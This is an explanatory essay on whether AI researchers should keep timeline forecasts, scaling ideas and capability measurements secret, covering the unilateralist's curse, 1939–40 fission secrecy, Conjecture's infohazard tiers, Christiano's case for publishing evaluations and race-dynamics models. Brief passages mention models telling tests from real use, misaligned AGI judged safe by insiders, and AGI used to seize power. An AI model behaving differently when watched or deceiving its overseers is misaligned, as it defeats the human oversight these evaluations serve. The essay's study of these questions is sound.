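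The author saw silence as a duty that ended when the secret got out, but a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that it never quite ends. Ideas become known by degrees, the contributor wrote, so even if a ship has "85% sailed", people shouldn't help it to 87%. Attention is limited, so reminding AI developers of a familiar idea can be harmful if it makes them think about it more. The contributor wanted researchers to share ideas about AI only in private with people they trusted, and advised anyone who found silence too difficult to stop thinking about AI.

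Both positions assume that talk about scaling influences AI companies, but whether it has done so is a factual question. The forum contributor's version is also very hard to follow, because it forbids discussing an idea no matter how widely known the idea already is. People who worry about AI could never publicly discuss the main reason for expecting it soon, even when everyone who builds it already accepts that reason.

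### The unilateralist's curse

Whether a secret stays safe depends on the least cautious person who knows it. The philosophers Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They considered groups of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take an action that affects everybody. Each person estimates whether the action would do good, so a harmful action happens whenever one of them is too optimistic.

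Suppose that 20 people know an idea which would do more harm than good if published. Each of them judges carefully and has only a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. So the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

With 5 people the chance would be about 23%, and with 100 it would be over 99%. For the chance with 20 people to fall to 5%, each person could err only about once in 390 such decisions, and very few people have judgement that good.

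Changing the procedure is easier. Suppose each of the 20 consults one other person before publishing and goes ahead only if that person agrees. If the second opinion is also wrong 5% of the time, independently of the first, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%, and the chance that any of the 20 publishes falls to about 5%. The person who recommended the overhang post did something like this by asking others first.

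The model is limited because the people in this dispute read the same essays and talk to one another, so their mistakes aren't independent. If all 20 always made the same mistake, the chance of publication would be 5%, the same as for one person. Friends who share misconceptions are also less useful as a check than the calculation suggests.

It also assumes that publishing would be harmful. Letting any member veto publication protects the group from its most reckless member, but it can also let the most anxious member block a useful idea. If each of 20 members has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to such an idea, the group will suppress it 64% of the time.

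Finally, if researchers at AI companies are likely to think of the idea themselves, complete silence among the 20 would only keep it from them until they do. That delay could still be valuable, but the 64% doesn't measure how much harm a leak would cause.

### The precedent of nuclear fission

Physicists tried to keep this kind of secret before the Second World War. At the start of 1939, they learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction might follow, and possibly a bomb. In February, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to raise the possibility of withholding results on this question.

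In March, Szilard and Enrico Fermi found at Columbia University that the extra neutrons existed. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to delay publication. Joliot-Curie refused. He thought the proposal was reasonable but too late, because news of related American work had already reached the press. In April his team published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons for each nucleus that split. The estimate was somewhat too high, but it was easily enough to make a chain reaction plausible. The Americans then published as well.

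Within days of the French paper, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about the prospect of a new explosive. Physicists in Britain also alerted their government. Vaniver feared this pattern, in which published evidence that a weapon may be possible leads several groups to work on it. The episode also shows how one refusal can defeat an agreement, though Joliot-Curie may have been right that little was left to protect.

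Szilard had more success in 1940. He held back his own paper on chain reactions in uranium and graphite. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, agreed to withhold a paper on turning the common form of uranium into a new material that might fuel a bomb. Szilard also pressed Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite absorbs very few neutrons and could therefore help sustain a chain reaction. Fermi was annoyed but gave way. But that June, two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists protested. American physicists were by then organising a committee to screen papers on fission before journals printed them.

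Fermi's unpublished graphite measurement is the best evidence that secrecy worked. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite and got a discouraging result, probably because his sample was impure. The German project relied on heavy water instead, which was scarce. If Fermi had published, the Germans might have noticed the error. But the historian Mark Walker found that German army officials had heard that impurities might be to blame and still chose heavy water, because pure graphite looked too expensive. Historians tend to give more weight to the German decision in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale. Secrecy may have delayed the Germans, but it probably didn't decide the outcome.

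Other evidence from the period is less favourable to secrecy. In the summer of 1940, the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had an idea much like Turner's without seeing Turner's paper. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing about fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. Bostrom later warned that concealment can backfire in this way.

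Vaniver's comparison was with discussing whether nuclear weapons were possible, which physicists failed to keep secret. They had more success hiding a specific number that a competitor needed and could easily get wrong. Secrecy was also easier because the field was small, it had few important journals, and the war helped persuade people who were reluctant. The scaling hypothesis is more like the question of whether nuclear weapons were possible than like that number, and OpenAI had already published its evidence for the hypothesis.

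### How much a secret slows safety work

The most serious objection to secrecy is that safety researchers need ideas too. If they share less, they progress more slowly, and one group may withhold a result that another group needs.

The Effective Altruism Forum contributor accepted that secrecy would make safety work harder but thought the race between safety research and work on more powerful AI mattered more. In this view, a publication helps if it speeds up safety research more than it speeds up the development of powerful AI. If it saves six months of safety research and brings dangerous AI three months closer, safety researchers gain three months. The contributor thought publication almost always loses time, because far more people, with far more money, are trying to build powerful AI, and they will use whatever they read.

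Publishing an idea may still help safety researchers more, even though there are fewer of them. A large and wealthy field is more likely to discover the idea without help, so a paper may save it only a few weeks, while it could save a small group of safety researchers a year. The idea may also be of little use to the larger field. Soares himself observed that machine-learning researchers weren't using MIRI's published theories, which suggests that publishing them had done little to speed up AI.

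One commenter in a related discussion proposed a compromise for ideas that would be important if true. If AI developers will have to discover the idea to build AGI, a safety researcher can think about it in private without sharing it. Other people lose little if the idea is wrong, and if it is right, someone else will eventually publish it and the researcher can then discuss it freely. This works best when the discovery comes long before AGI, because safety researchers who waited for the idea would have almost no time to prepare if it appeared only a few months before dangerous AI.

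The same commenter judged each case separately and found this stressful because they never knew whether they had decided correctly. An opponent thought most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about timelines. This opponent argued that frightened people take a small chance of doing harm seriously but dismiss an equally small chance of doing good. That is probably partly true, but it is a reason to estimate both chances more carefully. As the commenter replied, some disclosures might bring AI much closer for very little benefit, and people who refuse to consider this won't notice which ones.

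Most supposed secrets, though, are either wrong or already known. The people best able to recognise a correct idea about building AGI often work at the companies trying to build it. Vaniver's argument is therefore strongest for an idea that is specific, probably correct, easy to use and unlikely to occur to a competitor soon. An unpublished training method might meet those conditions, but a general belief that AGI is near usually won't.

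### Other reasons for not naming a year

People also decline to give timelines for reasons unrelated to speeding up AI. Yudkowsky gave two in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), an essay criticising attempts to forecast AGI by comparing computers with brains. He thought that naming particular years harmed clear thinking, and feared that turning his intuitions into explicit probabilities would produce numbers worse than the intuitions. He also worried about his readers, because he had found AGI timelines "not great for one's mental health" and other people seemed to cope with them less well than he did.

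Yudkowsky did give a vague forecast. He acknowledged that his behaviour seemed to imply even odds of AGI by some date well before 2050, so readers could still learn that he expected it within a few decades.

Neither reason is a case of strategic silence. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's doubts about dates can explain the scaling hypothesis in full without attaching a year to it. Someone who shares Vaniver's fear can give a year without explaining the hypothesis. Concern for readers' mental health can be a reason to withhold either one, because a frightening explanation can distress people as much as a date can. When a well-known researcher declines to give a timeline, outsiders often can't tell which of these motives the researcher has, or whether the researcher is just unsure.

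## Giving a forecast but withholding the reasons

Someone who fears that explaining a forecast would speed up AI can still publish the forecast. In the 2019 discussion of Taylor's essay, the commenter who had listed four harms of poor public discussion suggested publishing a probability distribution over when AGI will arrive. The forecaster would say that Z% of the case for it rests on technical views they won't share, and would share the rest.

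The forecaster would share base rates and other "outside view" reasoning, which judges a case by comparing it to similar ones. For example, they might ask how long other ambitious technologies took to arrive, without mentioning neural networks. They would withhold their own picture of how someone will build AGI. The commenter saw very little risk in telling people which kinds of reasoning one finds persuasive, but some risk in publishing the outside-view reasoning, because readers might use a better understanding of the field to build more capable AI.

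The commenter didn't say how to measure Z. One way is to treat the published probability as a weighted average of the probability that the shared reasons support and the probability that the withheld reasons support. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, says that 40% of the case is private, and shows that the public reasons alone support a 30% chance. If x is the probability that the private reasons support, then

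0.4x + 0.6 × 30% = 50%

so x is 80%. Readers still can't tell whether the private reasons contain a discovery or a mistake, but they know how much the forecast depends on them. Competitors can do the same sum. If the private reasons point to a much earlier date than the public ones, the forecast may attract the attention that its author wanted to avoid.

Vaguer forecasts are less useful. MIRI once told its supporters that its researchers disagreed about timelines but, on average, thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. A forum user looking into MIRI's record believed it had never published the individual estimates, which would have helped build a track record for the people who made them.

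### Naming a date and naming a method

In 2021, a participant in the discussion of Taylor's account of MIRI separated two kinds of statement. Saying "timelines are short" on LessWrong seemed harmless. Saying that timelines are short because a particular line of research leads to AGI could be a problem in either of two cases:

- The line of research is obscure.
- The line of research is well known but not widely accepted, and the post adds new concrete evidence or good new arguments for it.

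The participant gave the scaling hypothesis as an example of a well-known but disputed idea. They argued that if the head of an AI company still wasn't betting on it after GPT-2, GPT-3 and everything Branwen and OpenAI had written, one more forum post endorsing it would hardly matter. They were more worried that a famous AI researcher or politician might contribute to an international race by announcing that a focused project could build AGI today.

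By this test, Branwen's essay was risky in 2020 because it offered new arguments for the scaling hypothesis, which few people then accepted. Summarizing it a year later would have been fine. But the test discourages people from publishing their best new arguments while leaving them free to repeat old ones. Outsiders may then reject short timelines because they have heard only a weak or outdated case for them.

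Another participant described an obscure idea from around 2014. A recording can be turned into a picture of its frequencies, so software made for images, such as programs that copy a painter's style, might also work on songs. The first similar paper this participant knew of came out in 2018. Posting the idea in 2014 might have led to such research sooner, but the idea might also have been bad, or nobody might have acted on it. If the person who had the idea couldn't tell even years later whether posting it would have mattered, judging such a risk in advance must be very hard.

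A sceptic doubted that the problem would come up often, because few people know the path to AGI precisely enough to reveal it. If someone did know it, others would probably find it soon anyway.

The participant who drew the distinction also noticed that people who can't justify their timelines in public may avoid mentioning them at all. The 2019 proposal helps because they can answer anyone who asks for reasons with "40% of my case is private."

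### Trusted checkers and written rules

Under that proposal, readers must take the forecaster's word for the private part. Carol, the mutually trusted checker from the 2019 discussion, could help if she reported both how dangerous the secret is and whether it supports the forecast. A training method might be dangerous to publish but still be weak evidence that AGI will arrive by 2040. But Carol would be one more person who could leak the secret.

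Conjecture, the AI company that Leahy and Alfour worked for, wrote down rules for keeping such secrets. Under Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, which the company shared publicly in 2022, information belongs to one of three tiers:

- Secret: only people named on a written list may know it.
- Private: members of particular groups may know it, such as the staff of Conjecture and of another safety organisation.
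- Public: anyone may know it.

Any new project that might conceivably make AI more capable was supposed to start as a secret. Leahy, the chief executive, had access to everything. To make private information public, everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to agree. The company was considering Yudkowsky and Christiano, among others, as outsiders. Unlike Carol, whose job was to assure the public that information should stay hidden, they would have helped decide whether to release it.

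The lists existed because, as Conjecture put it, "trust does not scale". The risk of a leak grows with the number of people, as with the unilateralist's curse. If each employee has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that they all do is 86% with three employees and 21% with 30.

The policy also treated some published techniques as hazardous. Employees weren't to reveal that Conjecture was using, or even interested in, a known method of training networks faster, because that would draw attention to the method.

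Conjecture's staff weren't supposed to volunteer that they were keeping a secret. If asked directly, they had to say that they followed a policy of hiding some things and explain why. They could mention that the company had secret projects even if they worked on none of them, so the admission revealed little about the speaker. But Conjecture advised them that it was usually easier and safer to talk about other work and avoid implying that any secrets existed.

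One reader expected outside advisers to take months over decisions that should take days. The reader also worried that only Leahy would know all the secrets, leaving him nobody to talk to about the company's whole strategy. They recommended that at least two people know all the secrets. Secrecy could therefore prevent people from correcting mistakes even inside the company.

Another reader asked what to do when trying to convince a friend that timelines are short. The rules dealt with projects, code and ideas, and didn't directly cover this case. The gap matters because people who work on a secret project will probably base their timelines partly on what they have seen there, and can't easily set that aside when a friend asks for a forecast.

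### Drafts that only some people see

Some forecasters have shared their reasons with a limited audience first. Cotra's best-known forecast concerned transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, partly by comparison with the human brain. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, posted in September 2020, Cotra invited LessWrong users to read her report in an open online folder and comment on it. She asked them not to spread it in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting its main graphs on Facebook or Twitter, because it didn't yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view and might contain errors. She didn't mention any fear of speeding up AI.

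Cotra did almost the opposite of what the 2019 commenter had proposed. She shared her reasons, including the code for her model, and tried to stop people from spreading the conclusion without them. But the report runs to over 200 pages with its appendices, according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, so most people who heard the conclusion probably never read the argument.

A few people had seen the argument much earlier. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* records that David Roodman reviewed the draft in April 2020, five months before Cotra's public post. His review was added to the folder of public reviews only later.

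In *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant explained why people share drafts privately. Some can't talk freely in public because they represent an organisation, know something semi-secret or want to discuss a hazardous idea. But the participant thought that for many documents, secrecy mattered less than a general sense of safety and trust. Private documents also seemed to produce the best conversations. An author may readily admit to a colleague that an important number is a guess, but defend it when a stranger attacks it online.

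Withholding the reasons for a forecast can divide readers into insiders, who see the reasons and help improve them, and outsiders, who see the conclusion but not the objections it survived. One person interested in AI strategy suggested keeping only the hazardous material within a draft-sharing network and discussing the rest in public, where more people could learn from it and find mistakes.

Defenders of private review reply that it can be more thorough than public debate. They can point to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which companies build AGI in 2027. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues reported drawing on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people, and they thanked many others for comments on drafts. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the website, said he had never seen a big writing project seek so much feedback. He recalled comments from dozens of people, perhaps hundreds,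 with a lot of attention to technical disagreements. He usually preferred public discussion to private documents, but made an exception here.

After publication, though, a critic found problems with the forecasting model behind the scenario, including that changing its starting conditions made little difference to the result. A member of the team said no reviewer had raised these criticisms. The team had sent a description of the model to everyone who received the later drafts, but almost nobody had looked at it. The few forecasters asked to review the model were there mainly to estimate its inputs, not to question its structure.

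So having many private reviewers is weak evidence that anyone has checked a particular part. Public critics choose what to examine, and may choose the part that friendly readers skipped. But private review can catch a mistake before newspapers repeat it, whereas this criticism came after a big publicity campaign. Cotra got private comments, then opened the draft to critics while asking people not to publicise it, which seems better than either kind of review alone.

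Readers also disagreed about whether the model had produced the date. Habryka thought it had barely influenced what most of the team believed and served more as a rough check. One of the scenario's authors said this understated its role. He had originally put even odds on AGI by 2027, based on arguments about scaling up training and a crude early version of the model. Later modelling and new evidence moved that estimate to 2028. The team kept 2027, which he still considered the single most likely year, because rewriting the scenario would have taken a lot of work without changing its implications. They explained this in a footnote.

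It would have helped if the team had told readers how much of the date came from the model and how much from judgement it hadn't written down, even though nobody was hiding a dangerous idea in this case.

Even detailed reasons often fail to reach the public. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, complained of substantial errors in news articles about its latest forecasts in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

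### Counting one forecast five times

People who hear only dates can also misjudge how many independent opinions they have heard. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that members of the effective altruism community were treating each other's timelines as separate evidence when all of them might come from the same ten or so people.

Suppose a researcher has private reasons to expect AGI by 2040 and tells five friends the date but not the reasons. The friends trust her, and each publicly predicts AGI by 2040. Before hearing all five predictions, an outsider had put the chance of this at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The outsider thinks a careful forecaster is three times as likely to predict AGI by 2040 if it will arrive by then as if it won't.

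The five predictions contain only one forecaster's evidence, so the outsider should multiply the odds by 3 once. That gives odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. If the outsider treats the friends as five independent forecasters, the odds become

(1/4) × 3^5 = 243/4

which is a probability of about 98%. The outsider has become almost certain of something that the evidence leaves slightly less likely than not.

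The outsider may also think the date is more precise than it is. If such forecasts typically miss by ten years in either direction, the average of five independent ones would typically miss by about 4.5 years (ten divided by the square root of five), while the average of five copies of the same forecast would still typically miss by ten.

Real friends usually add some thinking of their own, so the error is rarely this large. But withholding the reasons makes the error much harder to notice. If all five had given their reasons, the outsider would have heard the same argument five times. If the friends adjust the date a little, with one saying 2038 and another 2042, they will look even more independent.

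Something similar seems to have happened in 2018. A reader of Clarke's post remembered more than a dozen people saying that AI would soon reach a certain capability, because smart people they trusted had told them so. The reader asked a couple of them, who traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Almost nobody could or would explain the reasoning. As the reader remembered it, the prediction came true about a year later. It can be reasonable to trust a well-informed person, but the people repeating Hassabis's claim added little to what he had said.

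For *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) asked 91 forum users whose views on timelines they relied on most. The two most common answers were Cotra and the respondent's own independent view, each given at least twice as often as any other. Clarke also grouped Cotra with Christiano and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. The respondents chose to take part, and some may have liked to think of themselves as independent, so we can't tell from the survey how common deference is. People who relied on Cotra could at least read her report, which they couldn't do with a private forecast.

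Publishing reasons doesn't completely remove the problem. Another reader of Clarke's post warned that people may believe a technical argument has persuaded them when they are just trusting the person who made it.

Clarke recommended that people say whose views they are relying on when they give a timeline. This would usefully add to the 2019 proposal, because a forecaster could say how much of the private part is trust in a named person without revealing any method. But the name might reveal who has a secret. Conjecture wanted as few people as possible to know who was working on which secret project. Under such a rule, the five friends could all give their honest forecasts but couldn't tell the outsider that they shared a source.

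## Publishing measurements of what AI systems can do

A measurement of an existing AI system requires less trust than a forecast given without reasons, because anyone with access to the system can repeat the test. But by 2023 many people who feared an AI takeover thought measuring the general abilities of language models might do more harm than good, since striking results could attract investors and rivals.

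Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI to run the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, disagreed. The center's evaluations team, ARC Evals, which later became the separate organisation METR, tested whether language models were becoming capable enough to cause a catastrophe. At the team's request, Christiano (2023) explained in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* why he wanted it to publish more, though he spoke only for himself.

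### Christiano's estimates

Christiano wanted evaluators to share their test tasks, their results, and descriptions of what each system did well or badly. He was especially interested in language model agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly to plan, use tools and work through a long task. An agent's performance depends partly on the program around the model, so a detailed account of a test may teach readers how to build a slightly better agent. Christiano was willing to publish such details when evaluators couldn't easily separate them from the results.

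Christiano thought that most of the risk over the next few years came from people being taken by surprise. A company that underestimates its own model may guard it poorly against theft, or wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also seemed to respond mainly to what AI systems could already do. He believed that a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

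Publication could also speed up AI, by persuading people who had underestimated it to invest more or by showing researchers which weaknesses to fix. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of publication were 5 to 10 times larger than the harm from this acceleration.

He thought publishing would do little harm, for several reasons. People who worked with language models already understood their abilities well, so published results would mostly inform outsiders. The people most eager to scale up AI were also short of computers and trained scientists, so more enthusiasm would lead to less progress than it otherwise might. And he doubted that many useful tricks depended on published evaluations. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently found that it could write out its reasoning step by step, an idea OpenAI had discussed before training the model.

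### Trading a day now for half a day later

Christiano also expected slower progress later to make up for some of the lost time. If companies spent billions on larger models but only millions on agents, easy improvements to agents would accumulate, and AI might improve very suddenly once companies spent more on agents. Making those improvements early would leave fewer for later. He guessed that if better agents sped up AI by one day, slower progress later would make up for about half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

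The returned time might also be more useful, because once AI systems are very powerful, researchers can study failures in systems much like the ones they fear. Christiano guessed that a day at that stage would be worth about two days now, and in many cases much more.

Let r be the number of days returned and v the value of a later day compared with a present one. Bringing progress forward by one day then produces a net gain, in present days, of

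vr − 1

| Days returned (r) | Later day worth 1 present day | Worth 2 | Worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +1.7 |

With Christiano's central guesses, the trade breaks even. His range also includes a return of 0.9, which gains 0.8 of a day, and a return of 0, which loses a whole day. This fits his description of himself as ambivalent about speeding up agents.

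The value of v depends on what people do with the later days. A day with very powerful AI is worth two days now only if safety researchers can study the system and governments are ready to respond. If a company keeps its best model secret, outsiders may get very little from the extra time.

The value of r depends on where new money goes. In a footnote, Christiano pointed out that the average return across all kinds of progress must be zero, because accelerating everything by one day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer. He thought software improvements probably had a positive return, while more and better chips had a return well below zero. If the return on chips were −0.5, we would lose the equivalent of two present days for each day of acceleration. An evaluator can't control whether an impressed investor pays for better agents or a chip factory.

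These numbers also affect Christiano's claim that the benefits are 5 to 10 times as large as the harms. Suppose a publication speeds up AI by one day, but 0.4 of a day comes back later, when time is worth twice as much. The returned time makes up for 0.8 of a day, so the net loss is 0.2 of a day, and benefits five times as large are worth one day. If no time comes back, the loss is a full day and the same benefits only equal it. Christiano had other reasons to expect little harm, but a reader who doesn't believe time comes back should still lower Christiano's ratio.

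### Objections from readers

Christiano thought agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI because they work through steps that people can understand. One commenter doubted that this would last, expecting developers to train whole systems on complicated tasks by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, which would make their reasoning harder to follow. Reinforcement learning has since become much more important, so the commenter was probably right about the direction of research.

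But the same commenter thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall. Another reader, also unsure whether faster progress on agents was harmless, thought understanding AI was valuable enough to justify substantial sharing. Christiano agreed that the two arguments were independent, so the case for publishing can hold even if agents turn out to be dangerous.

A more damaging objection was that investment in agents also gives people experience building them, so the industry will be ready to use better models when they arrive. This would reduce r, perhaps below zero. Christiano had heard similar claims about momentum and thought the previous ten years of AI were evidence against them, though he admitted that the question wasn't simple.

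Another reader noticed that Christiano's trade assumes people will live to use the time they get back. If there is a 10% chance that the next big improvement kills everyone first, the trade loses 0.1 of a day under his central guesses instead of breaking even.

One commenter thought the case for building and testing a dangerous kind of agent depended on what other people would have done anyway. If hobbyists are about to release one, testing it first in a controlled setting is an improvement, but building a better version that nobody else would have tried is much harder to defend.

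Another worry was that companies would compete for the best score on a dangerous-capability test. The commenter who raised it suggested publishing only the highest score on each task, without naming the model. A member of the evaluations team replied that the team had published the number of agents that completed each task, which also made models harder to compare. The team's report on GPT-4 and Claude left out transcripts, details of the agents and most of the discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. Christiano thought the team should eventually share much more.

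### Cotra's survey

Later in 2023, Cotra faced the same question as a funder. She wanted Open Philanthropy to pay researchers to measure what systems built from language models could do in the real world. She expected this work to bring superhuman AI closer, but thought it would do more good by convincing people that timelines were short, if they were, and by letting people base precautions on measured capabilities.

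To avoid the unilateralist's curse, Cotra first surveyed 47 relatively senior people who had worked full time for years on reducing existential risk from AI. Thirty replied:

- 25 were positive or leaned positive.
- 1 leaned negative.
- 4 had no idea.

Their first reactions were less confident. Sixteen liked the plan immediately, while eleven felt torn or found it complicated.

Soares was one of the four who had no idea. He thought there was a good chance that evaluations would create a false sense of security and fail to measure the real problems. Even if they succeeded, he saw no workable plan for responding when they revealed dangerous capabilities. He would rather have put the effort into hard limits on what developers could build. Evaluations might help enforce such limits, but he didn't expect people to use them that way. His doubts concern the benefits in Christiano's estimate, because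 evaluations aren't worth even a small acceleration if nobody acts on the results.

Habryka leaned positive, but his answer depended on what the grants paid for. He thought spending $5 million to train advanced models in a large variety of games would be bad, but training runs costing less than about $1 million were probably fine.

One critic said that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, and she chose whom to ask. Her email began by saying she wanted to launch the programme. The survey wasn't anonymous, so anyone who hoped for a grant had a reason not to object.

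Cotra had tried to include people from different schools of thought and had asked respondents to suggest any she had missed. She also disclosed that she was married to Christiano and that ARC Evals couldn't apply for the money. These steps don't remove the pressure on respondents, but support would fall below half of those who replied only if at least eleven of the 25 supporters were hiding their real view. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the plan, 25 of the 47 (53%) would have supported it. Cotra's choice of whom to ask is harder to correct for, since she might have picked a different 47 people.

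### When rivals know each other's strength

Competitors can also use published measurements to see how far ahead or behind they are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a mathematical model to examine whether knowing this makes them more reckless.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

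Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams' choices of precautions form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | High enmity, wide range of capability (e = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity, narrow range (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
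|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns because a team that learns it is weak knows it will probably lose unless it cuts corners. If teams know only their own capabilities, the winner cuts corners only when every team is weak. If they know everyone's, even a strong leader will cut corners when its rival is close behind, which makes public information the riskiest condition in the first column.

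In the second column, sharing information is safer than having each team know only its own strength. Halving the enmity doubles the precautions a leader takes for a given lead when capabilities are public, but increases a team's precautions by only a third when they are private. The percentages come from invented units and don't estimate the danger of a real race.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two competing states, if one state's score is ahead by d, its chance of winning is

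1 / (1 + exp(−md))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the race's decisiveness. When m is 0, each side has a 50% chance whatever its lead. A lead of 0.5 gives the stronger side a 62% chance if m is 1, and a 95% chance if m is 6.

Public information is a hazard only when the race is highly decisive. In one example, with high enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, it becomes riskier than private information once decisiveness (m) passes 6. Below that level, luck matters enough that even close rivals gain little by cutting corners. Keeping capabilities private can then be more dangerous, because a state may wrongly conclude that it is behind and take risks.

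Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its progress on long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States rapidly built up its own missiles in response. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40, but by 1965 it had produced over 1,000. A reliable public count might have slowed the race. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not set off a race, perhaps because its rivals didn't know how far behind they were.

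It is hard to say how decisive the race to build AGI is. In the model, high decisiveness is linked to a clear understanding of how effort leads to success. If the scaling hypothesis is correct and widely accepted, companies have a better idea of what more computation will achieve, which may make the race more decisive. Publishing capability measurements could then become more dangerous as agreement about scaling grows.

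In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues observed that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results and still invested significantly in safety. They tentatively favoured public knowledge of capabilities in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, but warned readers not to rely too much on any one model, including their own.

The two models are useful for judging how knowledge of a rival's strength affects precautions, but that is only part of the case for or against publishing. They leave out most of what Christiano was weighing. In both, a team's capability is fixed, so publication can't attract investment and bring AI closer. Neither includes a government that might see the results and make everyone be more careful.

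### The dispute over training AGI in secret

Evaluators can't publish measurements of a system they don't know about. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, guessed that 3 to 9 months typically passed between a company developing a new capability and the public hearing about it. He expected companies to keep AGI secret for longer because they would fear a public backlash, government intervention and faster competition.

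A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was safe. Kokotajlo thought they would probably believe it was safe when it was actually misaligned, meaning that its goals differed from those its makers intended. If they managed to control it, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

Kokotajlo once thought that openness would cause an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners or using AGI to seize power. He changed his mind because he came to expect rivals to race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to use spies to learn what was happening. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

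Kokotajlo proposed that a company whose models passed certain benchmark scores should have to publish its best internal results on every important measure of capability. It would also have to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it was still using internally, publish its argument that the system was safe, and let employees criticise that argument in public. He thought this could bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to checking for misalignment. He didn't want companies to release everything, and he hoped terrorists still wouldn't get the model itself.

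One participant in the discussion of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* was more worried about American companies speeding each other up, since they probably can't spy on one another as well as the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project. Internal results could point competitors towards the right research and help them raise very large sums. Competitors with access to a model could also train their own to imitate it.

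Someone replied that people in the industry and investors already knew roughly what was happening, while the public lacked credible sources and so found it easier to dismiss the same claims as hype. In this view, secrecy mainly stops outsiders from responding. They also asked whether companies would spend more on safety if their rivals were further behind. If they wouldn't, protecting the leading company's secrets does little for safety.

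The first participant accepted that openness would probably increase spending on safety, but thought it might be better for information to flow only from reckless companies to careful ones. A rule that applies to every company can't limit the flow to one direction. Another commenter doubted that more openness would prevent a few people from gaining extreme power, since somebody would still have to decide what goals a superintelligent AI should have.

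### What evaluators and companies publish in 2026

METR now publishes results for individual models. Its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* explained that most tasks in the original test took people eight hours or less, so METR needed much longer ones as AI progress sped up. A METR researcher had also gone beyond measuring existing systems and published a model forecasting when AI might do nearly all AI research.

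The measurements have become less precise as the models have improved. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) described a correction that lowered recent models' results by up to 20% but changed earlier models' results less. When a model can do almost every task on a test, small choices in the analysis greatly affect its estimated limit.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's tests of abilities that could speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that leading models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

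The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer can check many answers in coding and mathematics, which makes it easier to train and test models on those subjects. A test limited to such tasks therefore tends to overstate how capable AI is at research as a whole.

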